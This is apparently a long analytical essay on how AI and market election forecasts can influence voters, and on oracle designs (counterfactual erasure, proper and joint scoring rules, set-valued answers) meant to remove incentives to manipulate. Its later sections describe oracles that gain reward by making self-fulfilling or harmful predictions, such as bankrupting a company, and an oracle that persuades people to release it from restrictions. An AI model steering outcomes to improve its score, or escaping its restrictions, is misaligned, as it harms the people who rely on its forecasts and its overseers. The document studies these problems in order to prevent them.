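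Before Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor on 11 August, Kalshi and Polymarket both gave Francesca Hong roughly a 95% chance of winning, and the polls also pointed to an easy win. David Crowley beat her by less than half a percentage point. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*, lists two earlier misses. In June the markets gave Spencer Pratt, a reality-television star, about a 75% chance of reaching the final round of the Los Angeles mayoral election, but he came third. In May Kalshi gave the Kentucky congressman Thomas Massie a similar chance of winning his primary, which he lost.

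Kalshi's founders replied that a 5% chance is not zero, and they are right that one upset can't prove a forecast wrong. Three upsets look worse, because if the forecasts were right and the races independent, the chance of all three favourites losing would be 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.3%. But journalists picked these races because the favourites lost, out of a much larger number in which the favourites won, so a fair test would have to include every race. Kalshi says that events its markets rate at 60% happen nearly 60% of the time, but that is an average over all kinds of events. Its forecasts of primaries, where there are fewer good polls, could still be poor.

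A forecast could also do harm without changing any votes, by making people distrust the result. As officials counted the votes in Los Angeles, right-wing influencers cited Pratt's odds as evidence of fraud, and some of their posts carried "paid partnership" labels. *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kalshi later forbade its paid partners to question the accuracy of official results. In a survey described in *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (Democracy Docket, 2026), more than a third of likely voters said they would have less confidence in an election whose outcome differed from the market odds.

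Jared DeMarinis, who runs Maryland's elections, also fears that lopsided odds will keep people at home, and he has forbidden poll workers to bet on elections. More than half of states prohibited such betting in at least some circumstances (Dayak, 2026), but courts had yet to settle whether those laws applied to prediction markets.

Another fear is that a rich supporter could buy a candidate's contracts to make the candidate look like the front-runner. In Levy (2026), *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers*, Kalshi's general counsel says this would fail in a busy market because other traders would profit by betting against the false price, which would correct it. Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, cites Colin Camerer's research on horse racing as a warning, because one large bet led other people to back the same horse. In his 1998 article, however, Camerer reported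 that some bettors followed the large bets and others did the reverse, and the net effect was close to zero.

However, *Gambling on Democracy* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) describes the vast majority of election markets as extremely thin, and attributes 68% of the betting to the top 1% of bettors. Yoon cites research finding that a $3,500 bet could move the price in 97% of midterm markets by five cents or more. A distorted price may recover within hours, but by then a campaign could have sent donors a screenshot of it.

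Fake polls can also move prices. After Bass shared Median's poll, Kalshi's price for her victory rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes, and about twenty Polymarket accounts bought thousands of contracts on her. Median denied that anyone involved held a position in the markets. Its polls on Wisconsin and Nevada had no visible effect on prices.

### Reach without proof of influence

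These cases show that wrong figures reached voters, but not how voters responded. The monitoring project's researchers asked the questions themselves, so the 869 answers went to them and not to voters, though real users presumably received similar ones. Someone who read such an answer may have ignored it or already expected the same result.

No published experiment appears to have measured how an AI system's forecast affects votes. The closest evidence is a survey on prediction markets, supported by the Brennan Center for Justice and described in *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters* (Lee, 2026). In that survey, market odds shifted voters' views of which candidates were electable. This matters most in primaries, where people often look for a candidate who can win in November, and in races with several candidates, where they may vote strategically. But people who think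 a candidate can win may still not vote for that candidate. In Gerber and colleagues' study, real polls changed what Americans expected without detectably changing whether they voted.

The Wisconsin primary result alone cannot show whether a forecast helped or hurt Hong, because it fits either effect. In a simplified two-candidate race, a forecast that put her 23 points ahead, as Median's fake poll did, would give her 61.5% of the vote. She lost by about half a point, so she got roughly 49.75%. If voters believed the forecast, a weak underdog effect (k = −0.05) would have lowered her share by 0.6 points, and she would have won without the forecast. A bandwagon effect of k = 0.14, as in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment, would have raised her share by 1.6 points, and she would have lost by more without the forecast. In both cases, most of the 12-point miss comes from error in the forecast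 before voters reacted to it.

### Lessons for deployment

Developers can take some precautions before there is proof of influence, starting with how they present forecasts. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that people routinely treat an 80% chance as nearly certain in public discussion, and Westwood and colleagues found that people who read a chance of winning expect a much larger margin than people who read a vote share. A chatbot should therefore give both the chance of winning and the forecast vote share, and state how far such forecasts usually miss. The developer can test the wording by asking a sample of users what result they expect after reading it. If they expect 60% after reading a vote share forecast of 52%, the answer has misled them even though all its numbers are correct.

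Mistakes also matter more when millions of people rely on one source. Suppose 25 pollsters each make an independent error of about 3 points, and voters divide their attention equally among them. The errors mostly cancel, leaving an average error of about 3/√25, or 0.6 points. With k at 0.14, that moves the vote by less than 0.1 points. If all voters instead consult one AI system with a 3-point error, no other errors offset it, and the vote moves by about 0.4 points. Real pollsters share some errors, as the Republican lean of the 2026 polling averages shows, so the true difference is smaller.

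A partisan lean in polls also affects many races at once. Verasight's synthetic polls leaned towards Republicans by 5.7 points in the margin, or 2.85 points in vote share. If every voter had seen and believed them, a k of 0.14 would have added an average of 0.4 points to the Republican vote share across the 14 states. A shift that small would rarely change who wins a race, but control of the Senate can depend on one or two close seats.

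Asking a second chatbot doesn't solve this for voters if both chatbots take their figures from the same poll tables. More than half of the answers that quoted Wedgewood cited 270toWin. Developers could trace each figure to the pollster that produced it and count each poll once, however many sites repeat it. They could also stop using a poll in answers as soon as a major aggregator drops it.

Outsiders can't easily check what a chatbot tells each user. Everyone who opens a newspaper sees the same forecast, so rival pollsters can dispute it. A chatbot may give a different forecast to someone who has mentioned supporting a party, or who asks in another language. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports substantial differences in accuracy between services and significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish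 questions. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, call for continuous monitoring so that the public can understand how AI affects politics. Asking standard questions, as the midterm project did, catches widespread errors but misses answers that depend on a user's history. Developers could partly address this by publishing daily the range of forecasts their system gave for each race, broken down by language, without revealing any conversations.

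Refusing to forecast elections is the simplest precaution for chatbots, but like a long poll blackout, it would favour the campaigns and banks that can pay for private forecasts. Voters might also turn to a prediction market price that one trader can move with a few thousand dollars. Refusing only while people are voting is easier to defend, for the same reasons as a ban on exit polls.

### Accurate and harmful

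A forecasting system that stays accurate after release can still be unsafe. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a medical model can harm patients and still predict well, because the harm makes its predictions come true. In the paper's example, a model predicts how long cancer patients will survive, and doctors use it to spare those with a poor outlook from radiotherapy, but patients with fast-growing tumours may benefit from it most.

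Suppose, for example, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones, and doctors treat everyone. Eighty of the first group and 50 of the second survive for two years. The model correctly learns that fast-growing tumours are more dangerous. Doctors then stop treating patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20 in 100 survive.

A common measure of such a model is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. After the doctors started using the model, 30 more patients died, but this measure rose from 0.66 to 0.80 because the two groups' outcomes moved further apart.

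A calibration check would have caught the problem at first, because the model predicted that 50% of the second group would survive and only 20% did. But if the developers retrain it on the new data, it will predict 20% and be right as long as doctors keep withholding treatment. An oracle that predicts lost seats for a party manager could improve its record in the same way.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, and is therefore useless for deciding on treatment. But many people would want a public election forecast to leave the outcome unchanged. Because each election happens only once, a forecaster would need hundreds of comparable races to check the forecast's calibration with any precision.

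### Measuring influence

To measure a forecast's influence, a developer needs to know what would have happened without it. The developer would first record every forecast, with its date, before anyone outside the company sees it, so that the company can't choose its best forecasts afterwards. It could then release forecasts in a random half of the races, keep the rest sealed, and check whether leading candidates did better or worse than expected where voters could read the forecasts.

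The 63 races in the monitoring project are too few to detect a small effect. Margins typically miss the forecast by 6 points, so the difference between the two halves of the races would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is too large to detect an effect of half a point.

Randomly choosing which users see a forecast gives researchers a much larger sample. American officials keep public records of who voted, which researchers can match to users who agree to take part. If turnout is about 72%, reliably detecting a difference of half a percentage point takes roughly 126,000 people in each group, and a popular chatbot could provide that many. Votes are secret, so researchers would have to ask participants whom they voted for.

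Such an experiment could affect a real election. In 2010, researchers working with Facebook showed about 60 million users a message encouraging them to vote, and estimated that it produced 340,000 extra votes. Most of these came from the users' friends. If people who see a forecast also tell people who don't, comparing the two groups understates its effect. Developers could reduce the risk to the election by giving both groups accurate forecasts and varying only the format.

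Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a general measure of influence in *Performative Power* (2022). For each user u, let z(u) be what the user does now, and z_f(u) what the same user would do if the company changed its system in some way f. The company's performative power is

P = max over f of the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist is the size of the difference and E means the expected value. It is the largest average change in behaviour that the company could cause with the options open to it. If dist is 1 when a user changes vote and 0 otherwise, a power of 0.03 means that the company could change the votes of 3% of its users.

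This measure can detect influence that doesn't change the election result. In the earlier example of 1,000 voters, a poll led 30 people to switch from A to B and 30 from B to A, so the result stayed the same. If a chatbot had caused those switches, its performative power would be at least 0.06. A single experiment gives only a lower bound, because the company might have a more powerful option that nobody has tried. A company with high performative power may have done nothing wrong, but its mistakes, or a deliberate decision to favour one side, could have large effects.

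Outsiders can sometimes measure this power without the company's help. In *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt gave volunteers a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results and recorded how their clicks changed. A similar extension could hide or reword the election forecasts in a chatbot's answers for a random half of its volunteers. Researchers could then ask all the volunteers who they expected to win and whether they had voted.

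Researchers can occasionally measure a forecast's effect from existing records, without an experiment. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when this is possible. The usual obstacle is that the system calculates its forecast from the same facts that affect the outcome. Candidates given an 80% chance of winning do better than those given a 40% chance, but they also have better polls, more money and friendlier districts. If such facts completely determine the forecast, researchers can't use the records to separate its effect from theirs.

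Researchers can separate a forecast's effect from that of the race itself if the system adds some random variation to its forecasts, as some do to protect privacy, because two otherwise identical races will then have different published figures. They can also do this if the system reports broad categories. Suppose a chatbot calls a race "safe" when the leader's chance of winning is at least 90% and "likely" when it is lower. Races at 89% and 91% are nearly the same, but their voters read different labels, so a sudden jump in turnout at 90% would probably come from the label. This comparison measures the label's effect only near 90%, so it can't show what would happen if the chatbot called an even race safe, the kind of error that could do the most harm.

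## Oracles that predict as if nobody read the answer

Developers who grade an oracle on accuracy can reward it for influencing the outcome, as with the party manager who gave up a seat because an oracle called it lost. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a remedy called the counterfactual oracle, which is graded only on answers that nobody has read.

### Why accuracy can reward a harmful answer

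*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a widely trusted oracle that predicts share prices. If it predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, the prediction may bankrupt the company, and the oracle would then receive a perfect score for accuracy.

Such an answer can score better than an honest one. Suppose, for example, that a company has a 70% chance of surviving the year and the developers grade the oracle by squared error, where lower is better.

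| Published chance of survival | Real chance after publication | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |

If lenders believe the forecast of 0%, they call in their loans and the company fails. If they believe the forecast of 100%, they keep lending, but the company could still lose its main customer and fail. Failure is easier to guarantee than success, so the most harmful forecast scores best. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that highly predictable worlds are usually not good ones, because living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

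Training adjusts a system towards whatever scores better, and here the forecast of 0% does. The oracle doesn't need a grudge against the company or a wish for power to learn to give that forecast. When researchers say that an oracle has an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, they usually mean only that training favours those predictions because they score better.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose that developers avoid directly rewarding influence by never training on outcomes that published answers may have affected. But training only on old data may not determine how a system will behave after release. Hubinger and colleagues point out, as do Rubi and Johannes in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, that the oracle's own answers never affected anything in such data. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalises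 a system for taking its own influence into account. This is less worrying than the bankrupt company example, where the grades favour the harmful answer.

### Grading only the unread answers

The counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. A user asks about something that an automatic system can check later, such as a candidate's share of the vote.
2. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody sees yet.
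3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Usually it doesn't. The oracle then shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards does the user read the answer.
4. Occasionally the draw calls for an erasure. Nobody ever reads that answer. The automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o),

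where o is the answer, F the outcome, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a way of grading under which an honest forecast earns the best expected score as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event. With squared error, the expected score after an erasure is

−(m − o)² − v,

where m is the average outcome and v is its variance, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If people read the answer, m and v can both depend on o. The oracle can then score better by making the outcome more predictable, as the forecast of bankruptcy did. If nobody reads the answer, m and v stay the same whatever it is, and the best choice is o = m. The oracle thus learns to report the outcome to expect when nobody reads its answer, even though people read most of its answers.

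Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately modeled a worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from its restrictions, and release would normally earn it the highest reward. With erasure, that answer earns nothing, because the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero if people read the answer, and an unread answer can't persuade anyone.

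This argument holds only if the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic grader and the grader can check the answers to the questions. For example, an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors try the treatment after an erasure.

Developers must also grade each answer separately. An oracle graded on its total score over many questions could use the answers people read this year to make next year's questions with erased answers easier. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) restates the design as ordinary training in which a random draw picks the training examples after the system has answered. Dai warns that such training could still produce a system that optimizes for something other than the intended score. Armstrong's *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*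 (2019) explains that the design also works without rewards, for a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence.

### A simulation with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an erasure hid the prediction, profits ran from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. When investors and customers could see the prediction, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 when the oracle publicly predicted 6.

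The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on the published predictions stayed above zero because it was predicting what would have happened if nobody had read them.

The size of that remaining error follows from the rule for profits, although Armstrong and O'Rourke don't calculate it. If b is a company's profit when nobody reads the prediction, and p is the published prediction, the profit is

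0.7b + 0.6p.

If the oracle publishes b, the profit is 1.3b, so its answer is too low by 0.3b. Across the 26 companies, the average squared error is about 19, and more training can't reduce it. The typical miss is therefore about 4.4, compared with an average profit of 16.25 after publication.

A self-consistent prediction has to satisfy p = 0.7b + 0.6p, so p = 1.75b. For the company that would have made 6, the oracle would have to publish 10.5, and the company would then make 10.5. If developers kept retraining the oracle on published results, its prediction would move from b to 1.3b, then to 1.48b, and approach 1.75b.

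That oracle would be accurate but would have raised every profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle still raises profits by 30%, because erasure removes the reward for influence but leaves most of the influence in place.

The companies react far more strongly than voters probably do. Each extra point of predicted profit adds 0.6 points of actual profit, so k is 0.6, compared with about 0.14 in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment on policies. If k is 0.14 and a candidate would win 52% of the vote without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 52% raises the result to 52.3%. Pollsters routinely miss by much more than 0.3 points, so in an election the counterfactual answer would usually be accurate enough even after people had read it.

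### Twin diagrams and blank screens

Everitt and colleagues explain the design with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark a system's decisions and rewards. In the diagram of an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward, so the oracle can increase its reward by giving an answer that changes the world.

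The causal diagram for the counterfactual oracle shows the world twice, in a twin network. People read the answer in the actual world, where it affects what happens, but nobody reads it in the counterfactual world. The reward depends on the answer and on the counterfactual world, so no path of arrows leads from the answer through either world to the reward. The oracle can still change the actual world, but it gains no reward by doing so.

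Erasure is a practical way to approximate this diagram. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes it as switching at random between two modes. In read mode, the answer can influence the world, but the reward is always zero. In reward mode, the oracle is rewarded for accuracy, but nobody reads the answer. The oracle therefore never has both a reason to influence the world and a way to do it.

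In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) proposes a variant that needs no real erasures. The system learns a model of the world from its observations, then makes an altered copy in which people always see a blank screen instead of the oracle's answer. It finds the answer that would be the best prediction in that copy and displays it on the real screen, so users can read every answer.

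The system has to predict how people would behave if they saw no answer, but in practice they always see one. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to a different question, which told them nothing about the current one. For example, the system could learn how voters in Georgia behave without a forecast from days when users asked only about Ohio. But a forecast for Ohio may also reveal a national swing, which would give Georgians information about their own state. And if developers never hide a real answer, they can't directly check whether the system is right about how people behave without one.

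### How erasure differs from a poll blackout

A poll blackout withholds all new polls from the public in an attempt to keep forecasts from affecting the vote. A counterfactual oracle only estimates what the vote would be without that effect. Its developers withhold a few of its answers to train it, and the public reads the rest. If a chatbot forecasts 500 races and the developers erase 2% of the forecasts, voters in about 10 races see no forecast from it, while voters in the other 490 do.

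Erasure therefore does little to protect voters from a forecast's influence. A polling blackout would provide poor training data. Voters may still react to the last legal poll or to leaked ones, so the result doesn't show how they would have voted without polls. A national ban also covers every race at once, leaving none with new polls for comparison.

Random erasure does provide that comparison. The experiment suggested earlier, in which a developer seals the forecasts for randomly chosen races, could both train a counterfactual oracle and measure how much published forecasts shift votes. For either purpose, the developer would have to seal a race's forecasts for the whole campaign, because erasing the chatbot's answer in October would not undo its effect on voters who had read a forecast in September.

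### The answer describes a different world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes a world where the user never learns the answer, which is no longer the actual world once the user reads it. For example, if an investor reads that a company will make 6, the company will instead make 7.8. Heitzig would rather have the oracle report a set of values that still holds after people have read it.

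The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on why the question is asked. A party manager who asks whether a seat is lost probably wants to know its chances under the current plan before deciding whether to change it. Warnings, such as the earlier prediction that a student won't graduate, serve the same purpose. Holtman points out that people who ask about future risks generally hope for predictions that defeat themselves. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, an oracle graded on what happens after people read its answers would be penalized for a warning that helped people avoid the predicted outcome.

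Another reply is to ask for a separate forecast for each way people might respond, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) suggest in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. In one of their examples, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low, while a forecast of few cases leads it to do nothing, and cases rise. No single forecast is right, but the oracle can correctly forecast many cases without distancing and few with it. The party manager could likewise ask for the chance of holding the seat if the volunteers stay and the chance if they leave.

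This works when the answer affects the outcome only through the responses named in the question. It suits a forecast for a manager choosing between two options better than a public forecast that millions of voters may react to in different ways. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can reward incorrect conditional forecasts. The forecasts influence which response people choose, so an oracle might score better by steering people towards the response whose outcome is easiest to predict. Boeken and colleagues propose other scoring methods that avoid this problem.

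### People may notice that an answer is missing

Erasing a forecast can itself affect the vote. If voters are used to seeing a forecast for every race, some may suspect that the company is hiding bad news about a candidate when one is missing. The oracle then learns to predict a vote in which an expected forecast is missing, which differs from a vote in which nobody expected a forecast.

Voters' reactions to a missing forecast make the oracle's answer less useful but don't bring back the incentive to manipulate. Voters react the same way whatever the hidden answer was, so the oracle can't improve its score by choosing one answer over another. Developers could make the missing forecast less noticeable by routinely leaving out forecasts for many races.

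The oracle's incentive to influence the outcome can return if people try to replace an erased answer. Rubi and Johannes expect users to ask the same question again in different words. If a later answer is shown and resembles the erased one, the oracle could have influenced the outcome used for grading. For a similar reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question whose answer was erased. In an election, the developers would have to block every version of the question, including indirect ones such as which party will control the Senate.

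Hubinger and colleagues note that people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a system asked to imagine that nobody read its answer might conclude that something extraordinary had happened, such as a hostile AI taking over, and make predictions about that world. They suggest that people commit in advance to ignoring the answer whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, so that an unread answer would have an ordinary explanation. This helps only if the system believes that the number was really random, and they remain pessimistic about the approach.

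### Unread answers are scarce

With 500 races and a 2% erasure rate, the oracle gets only 10 graded answers per election. Erasing more would provide more training data but leave more users without an answer. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove a fundamental trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. They also find that retraining on data that predictions have distorted can improve the guarantees on how well a model will perform on new cases, so outcomes that followed published answers can still be useful. But using those outcomes to grade the oracle would again reward it for influencing them.

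Medical researchers face the same choice. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, studied a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors can give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases. If the developers then retrain the score on all the patients, it will underestimate the risk to women like those who were treated. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose withholding the score from the doctors of a random group of patients, called a holdout set, and using that group's outcomes to train the next version.

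For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the estimated best holdout set was 10,271 women, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313 women but almost the same expected number of cases (8,164 compared with 8,172), so the exact size hardly matters.

Elections are a much harder case because there are so few of them. Under simple assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues find that the best size for a holdout set grows with the square root of the population, so smaller populations need to hold out a larger share. Scaling their estimate by this rule gives a holdout set of about 360 out of 500 races. The calculation is crude, since the costs and the difficulty of prediction are quite different for elections, but it suggests that erasing 2% of races would be far too little. Developers would probably have to train the oracle on past elections first and use erasures only to correct it.

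Withholding an election forecast is easier to justify than withholding a medical score. Voters in a sealed race lose one source of information but can still read ordinary polls. Some women in the holdout set, however, may develop pre-eclampsia that aspirin would have prevented. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend the holdout by arguing that the alternatives make the score inaccurate for everyone.

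### Other forecasters still publish

Those ordinary polls create another problem, because voters still see them when the oracle's answer is hidden. This does little harm if the pollsters work independently of the oracle, since the oracle then learns to predict the vote that would follow from everyone else's polls.

The design can fail when several oracles forecast the same event. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own answer, but people will still see the other's, so the only predictions consistent with each other are self-fulfilling.

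The rule for company profits shows that this can completely undo the design. Suppose two counterfactual oracles publish predictions p and q for the same company, the public reacts to the average of the predictions it sees, and the two predictions are almost never hidden at the same time. When the first oracle's prediction is hidden, people still see q, so the profit is 0.7b + 0.6q, and the first oracle learns to predict that. The second likewise learns to predict 0.7b + 0.6p. Both equations hold only if p and q both equal 1.75b, the same answer an ordinary oracle would reach by retraining on published results.

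If both companies used the same random draw, they would withhold their answers at the same times, and each oracle would learn to predict b. A comment on Dai's post suggests coordinating like this. Two companies might manage it, but it would be much harder with every chatbot, pollster and prediction market whose forecasts draw on one another.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the oracle should predict a world with no powerful AI systems at all. Rubi and Johannes had already reached a similar conclusion, but noted that nobody knew how to train an oracle to do this, because developers can't observe outcomes in such a world. The oracle's predictions might also be of limited use for an election in which many voters ask chatbots about the candidates.

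## Oracles whose answers must hold after they are read

A counterfactual oracle's forecast may stop being correct once people have read it. An oracle could instead publish a self-consistent forecast, but there may be more than one.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a chance of p, the real chance becomes

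p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The second part is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct once published. Publishing 10% leaves the bank fairly safe, and publishing 90% probably ruins it. If an oracle must give a single answer, its choice therefore determines how safe the bank is, and the question "How likely is a run?" is no basis for choosing one answer over another.

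### Why scoring rules stop rewarding honesty

If the developers grade the newspaper's system by squared error, forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an average error of 0.09, and a forecast of 60% has an average error of 0.24. The 10% and 90% forecasts get the same grade even though the bank is probably safe after the first and probably ruined after the second. Forecasting that a run is certain gets a better grade than any of the three, because the announcement makes the real chance 94.6% and the average error falls to 0.054.

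All proper scoring rules, including squared error, give honest forecasters better scores for predictable events than for uncertain ones. If forecasters can make an event more predictable, they usually score best by giving up some accuracy to do so.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what it believes. The problem can arise even when people react only mildly to the forecast and only one forecast is self-consistent. Under fairly general assumptions about how people react, a self-consistent forecast almost never gets the best score unless it is 0% or 100%.

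If raising the published forecast by one point changes the event's real chance by at most α points, the forecast with the best expected squared error is off by at most α times its distance from 50%. Suppose α is 0.4 and the self-consistent forecast, which remains accurate after it is published, is 67%. The best-scoring forecast is then 100%, but publishing it makes the real chance 80%. Its error is 20 points, which is the limit for a 100% forecast (0.4 × 50). Its average squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.22 for the self-consistent forecast.

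In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear reactions to the forecast, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. That is equivalent to an error of about 7 percentage points in a two-candidate race.

With only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistent as the developers like, but the penalty for a small mistake must then vary enormously with the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. A system trained this way might be poor at forecasting close races. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the rule also gives the best score to either the highest or the lowest, which in the bank's case means 90% or 10%. With three or more outcomes, as in an election with three candidates,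 no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts that are arbitrarily close to correct.

Repeatedly retraining a system on past results doesn't reward it for influencing outcomes, because the outcomes stay fixed while developers adjust the forecast. But the starting point determines which self-consistent forecast the system reaches. In the bank example, a system that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. A prediction market with many small traders also settles near a self-consistent price. An accidental starting value may ruin the bank even though nobody chose that outcome to improve a score.

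### Setting two oracles against each other

An oracle that gives a separate forecast for each possible response, as Boeken and colleagues suggested, can still have a reason to influence which response people choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm that also applies to the party manager with a marginal seat.

Suppose the party has a 50% chance of holding the seat if the manager sends volunteers, and 25% otherwise. The developers grade the oracle by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the oracle reports both chances honestly, the manager sends the volunteers, and the expected score is log 0.5, or −0.69. If it reports only a 20% chance with volunteers, the manager sends them elsewhere. The developers then grade its honest forecast of 25%, and the expected score rises to

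0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 = −0.56.

A likely defeat is easier to predict than an even race. The false forecast was about an option the manager never tried, so no outcome can show that it was false.

Hudson proposes asking two oracles and giving each its own score minus its rival's. For each option, the manager believes the more favourable forecast. If one oracle forecasts 20% if volunteers are sent and the other honestly forecasts 50%, the manager sends the volunteers and the first oracle loses by 0.22. If both forecast 20%, they tie, but either could win by 0.22 by reporting 50% instead. Exaggerating doesn't help either, because the manager may then try the exaggerated option and discover the error. Making the result more predictable raises both oracles' scores equally, so neither gains an advantage.

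Hudson proves that when neither oracle can gain by changing its forecasts, the manager chooses the best option and gets honest forecasts for it. No other kind of scoring achieves this without building in a preference for particular outcomes. Developers are therefore unlikely to create this incentive for honesty by accident.

Hudson also tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Under ordinary scoring, models became more accurate about the action the simulated user chose, partly by steering the user towards predictable actions. After an early improvement, their accuracy across all actions fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Under joint scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results kept rising. Joint scoring also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. When the rival predictions came from slightly different versions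 of the same model, joint scoring worked faster than removing the reward for steering.

The main proofs assume that both oracles know the true probabilities, although the simulation suggests that the method can tolerate some disagreement. The list of responses also has to be detailed enough, or a prediction can still influence the outcome. In Hudson's example, a professor asks about restaurants without specifying the dishes, and an oracle that predicts a disappointing meal may lead the professor to order something cheap.

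The method is therefore hard to use for a public forecast, where nobody can list all the ways people might respond. Without that list, competition can itself reward an oracle for steering the outcome. Suppose two oracles both forecast a 90% chance of a bank run, and readers act on the average of the two forecasts. If one oracle switches to 0%, the average falls to 45% and the real chance of a run falls to about 41%. The oracle that switched then beats its rival, with an expected squared error of 0.41 compared with 0.48.

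### A range fixed in advance

Heitzig would remove the oracle's choice of answer but keep its influence, because people consult an oracle to act on what they learn. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a start-up is to succeed, and investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if the oracle announced them. If it gave no answer, the chance of success would be 40%. The 80% forecast is unstable, because a slightly lower figure would start a fall towards 10% and a slightly higher one would start a rise towards 90%.

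Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Requiring only that the real probability lie in the set after the oracle announces it does not settle which set to report. A set containing only 10% meets this requirement, and so does one containing only 90%, so the oracle would still have to choose. The range from 0% to 100% also meets it but is useless.

Under a stricter requirement, the oracle's answer must be a set of exactly those probabilities that could result if readers act on the whole set, on any part of it, or as if they had received no answer. Several sets may qualify, but a theorem about ordered sets guarantees that one of them is contained in all the others, and the oracle reports that one. The designers fix this rule in advance, so the oracle doesn't choose which set to report. If the answer has no influence on the outcome, the set contains only one probability,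 which is an ordinary forecast.

To build the set, the oracle starts with 40%, the chance if it gives no answer. Announcing 40% would discourage investors and lower the chance to 31%, so the set must also include 31%. Announcing 31% would lower the chance to 23%, and the figures continue down towards 10%. Readers might also react to several of these values together, so the set must include the chances that would result. Heitzig assumes that an uncertain answer unsettles the founder and pulls the chance back towards 40%. The finished set then contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, because the figures start below the 80% threshold and never cross it.

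A set full of gaps is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers allowing only unbroken ranges. The answer then has a simple form if the reaction meets two conditions:

- Raising a single published figure never lowers the real chance, and small changes in the figure never cause jumps.
- Announcing a range never produces a chance outside those that its individual values would produce.

Under these conditions, the range runs from the chance of the outcome if no answer is given to the self-consistent forecast reached by starting at that chance and correcting repeatedly. For the start-up, the range would be 10% to 40%, but the example breaks the second condition because the founder reacts to the uncertainty itself.

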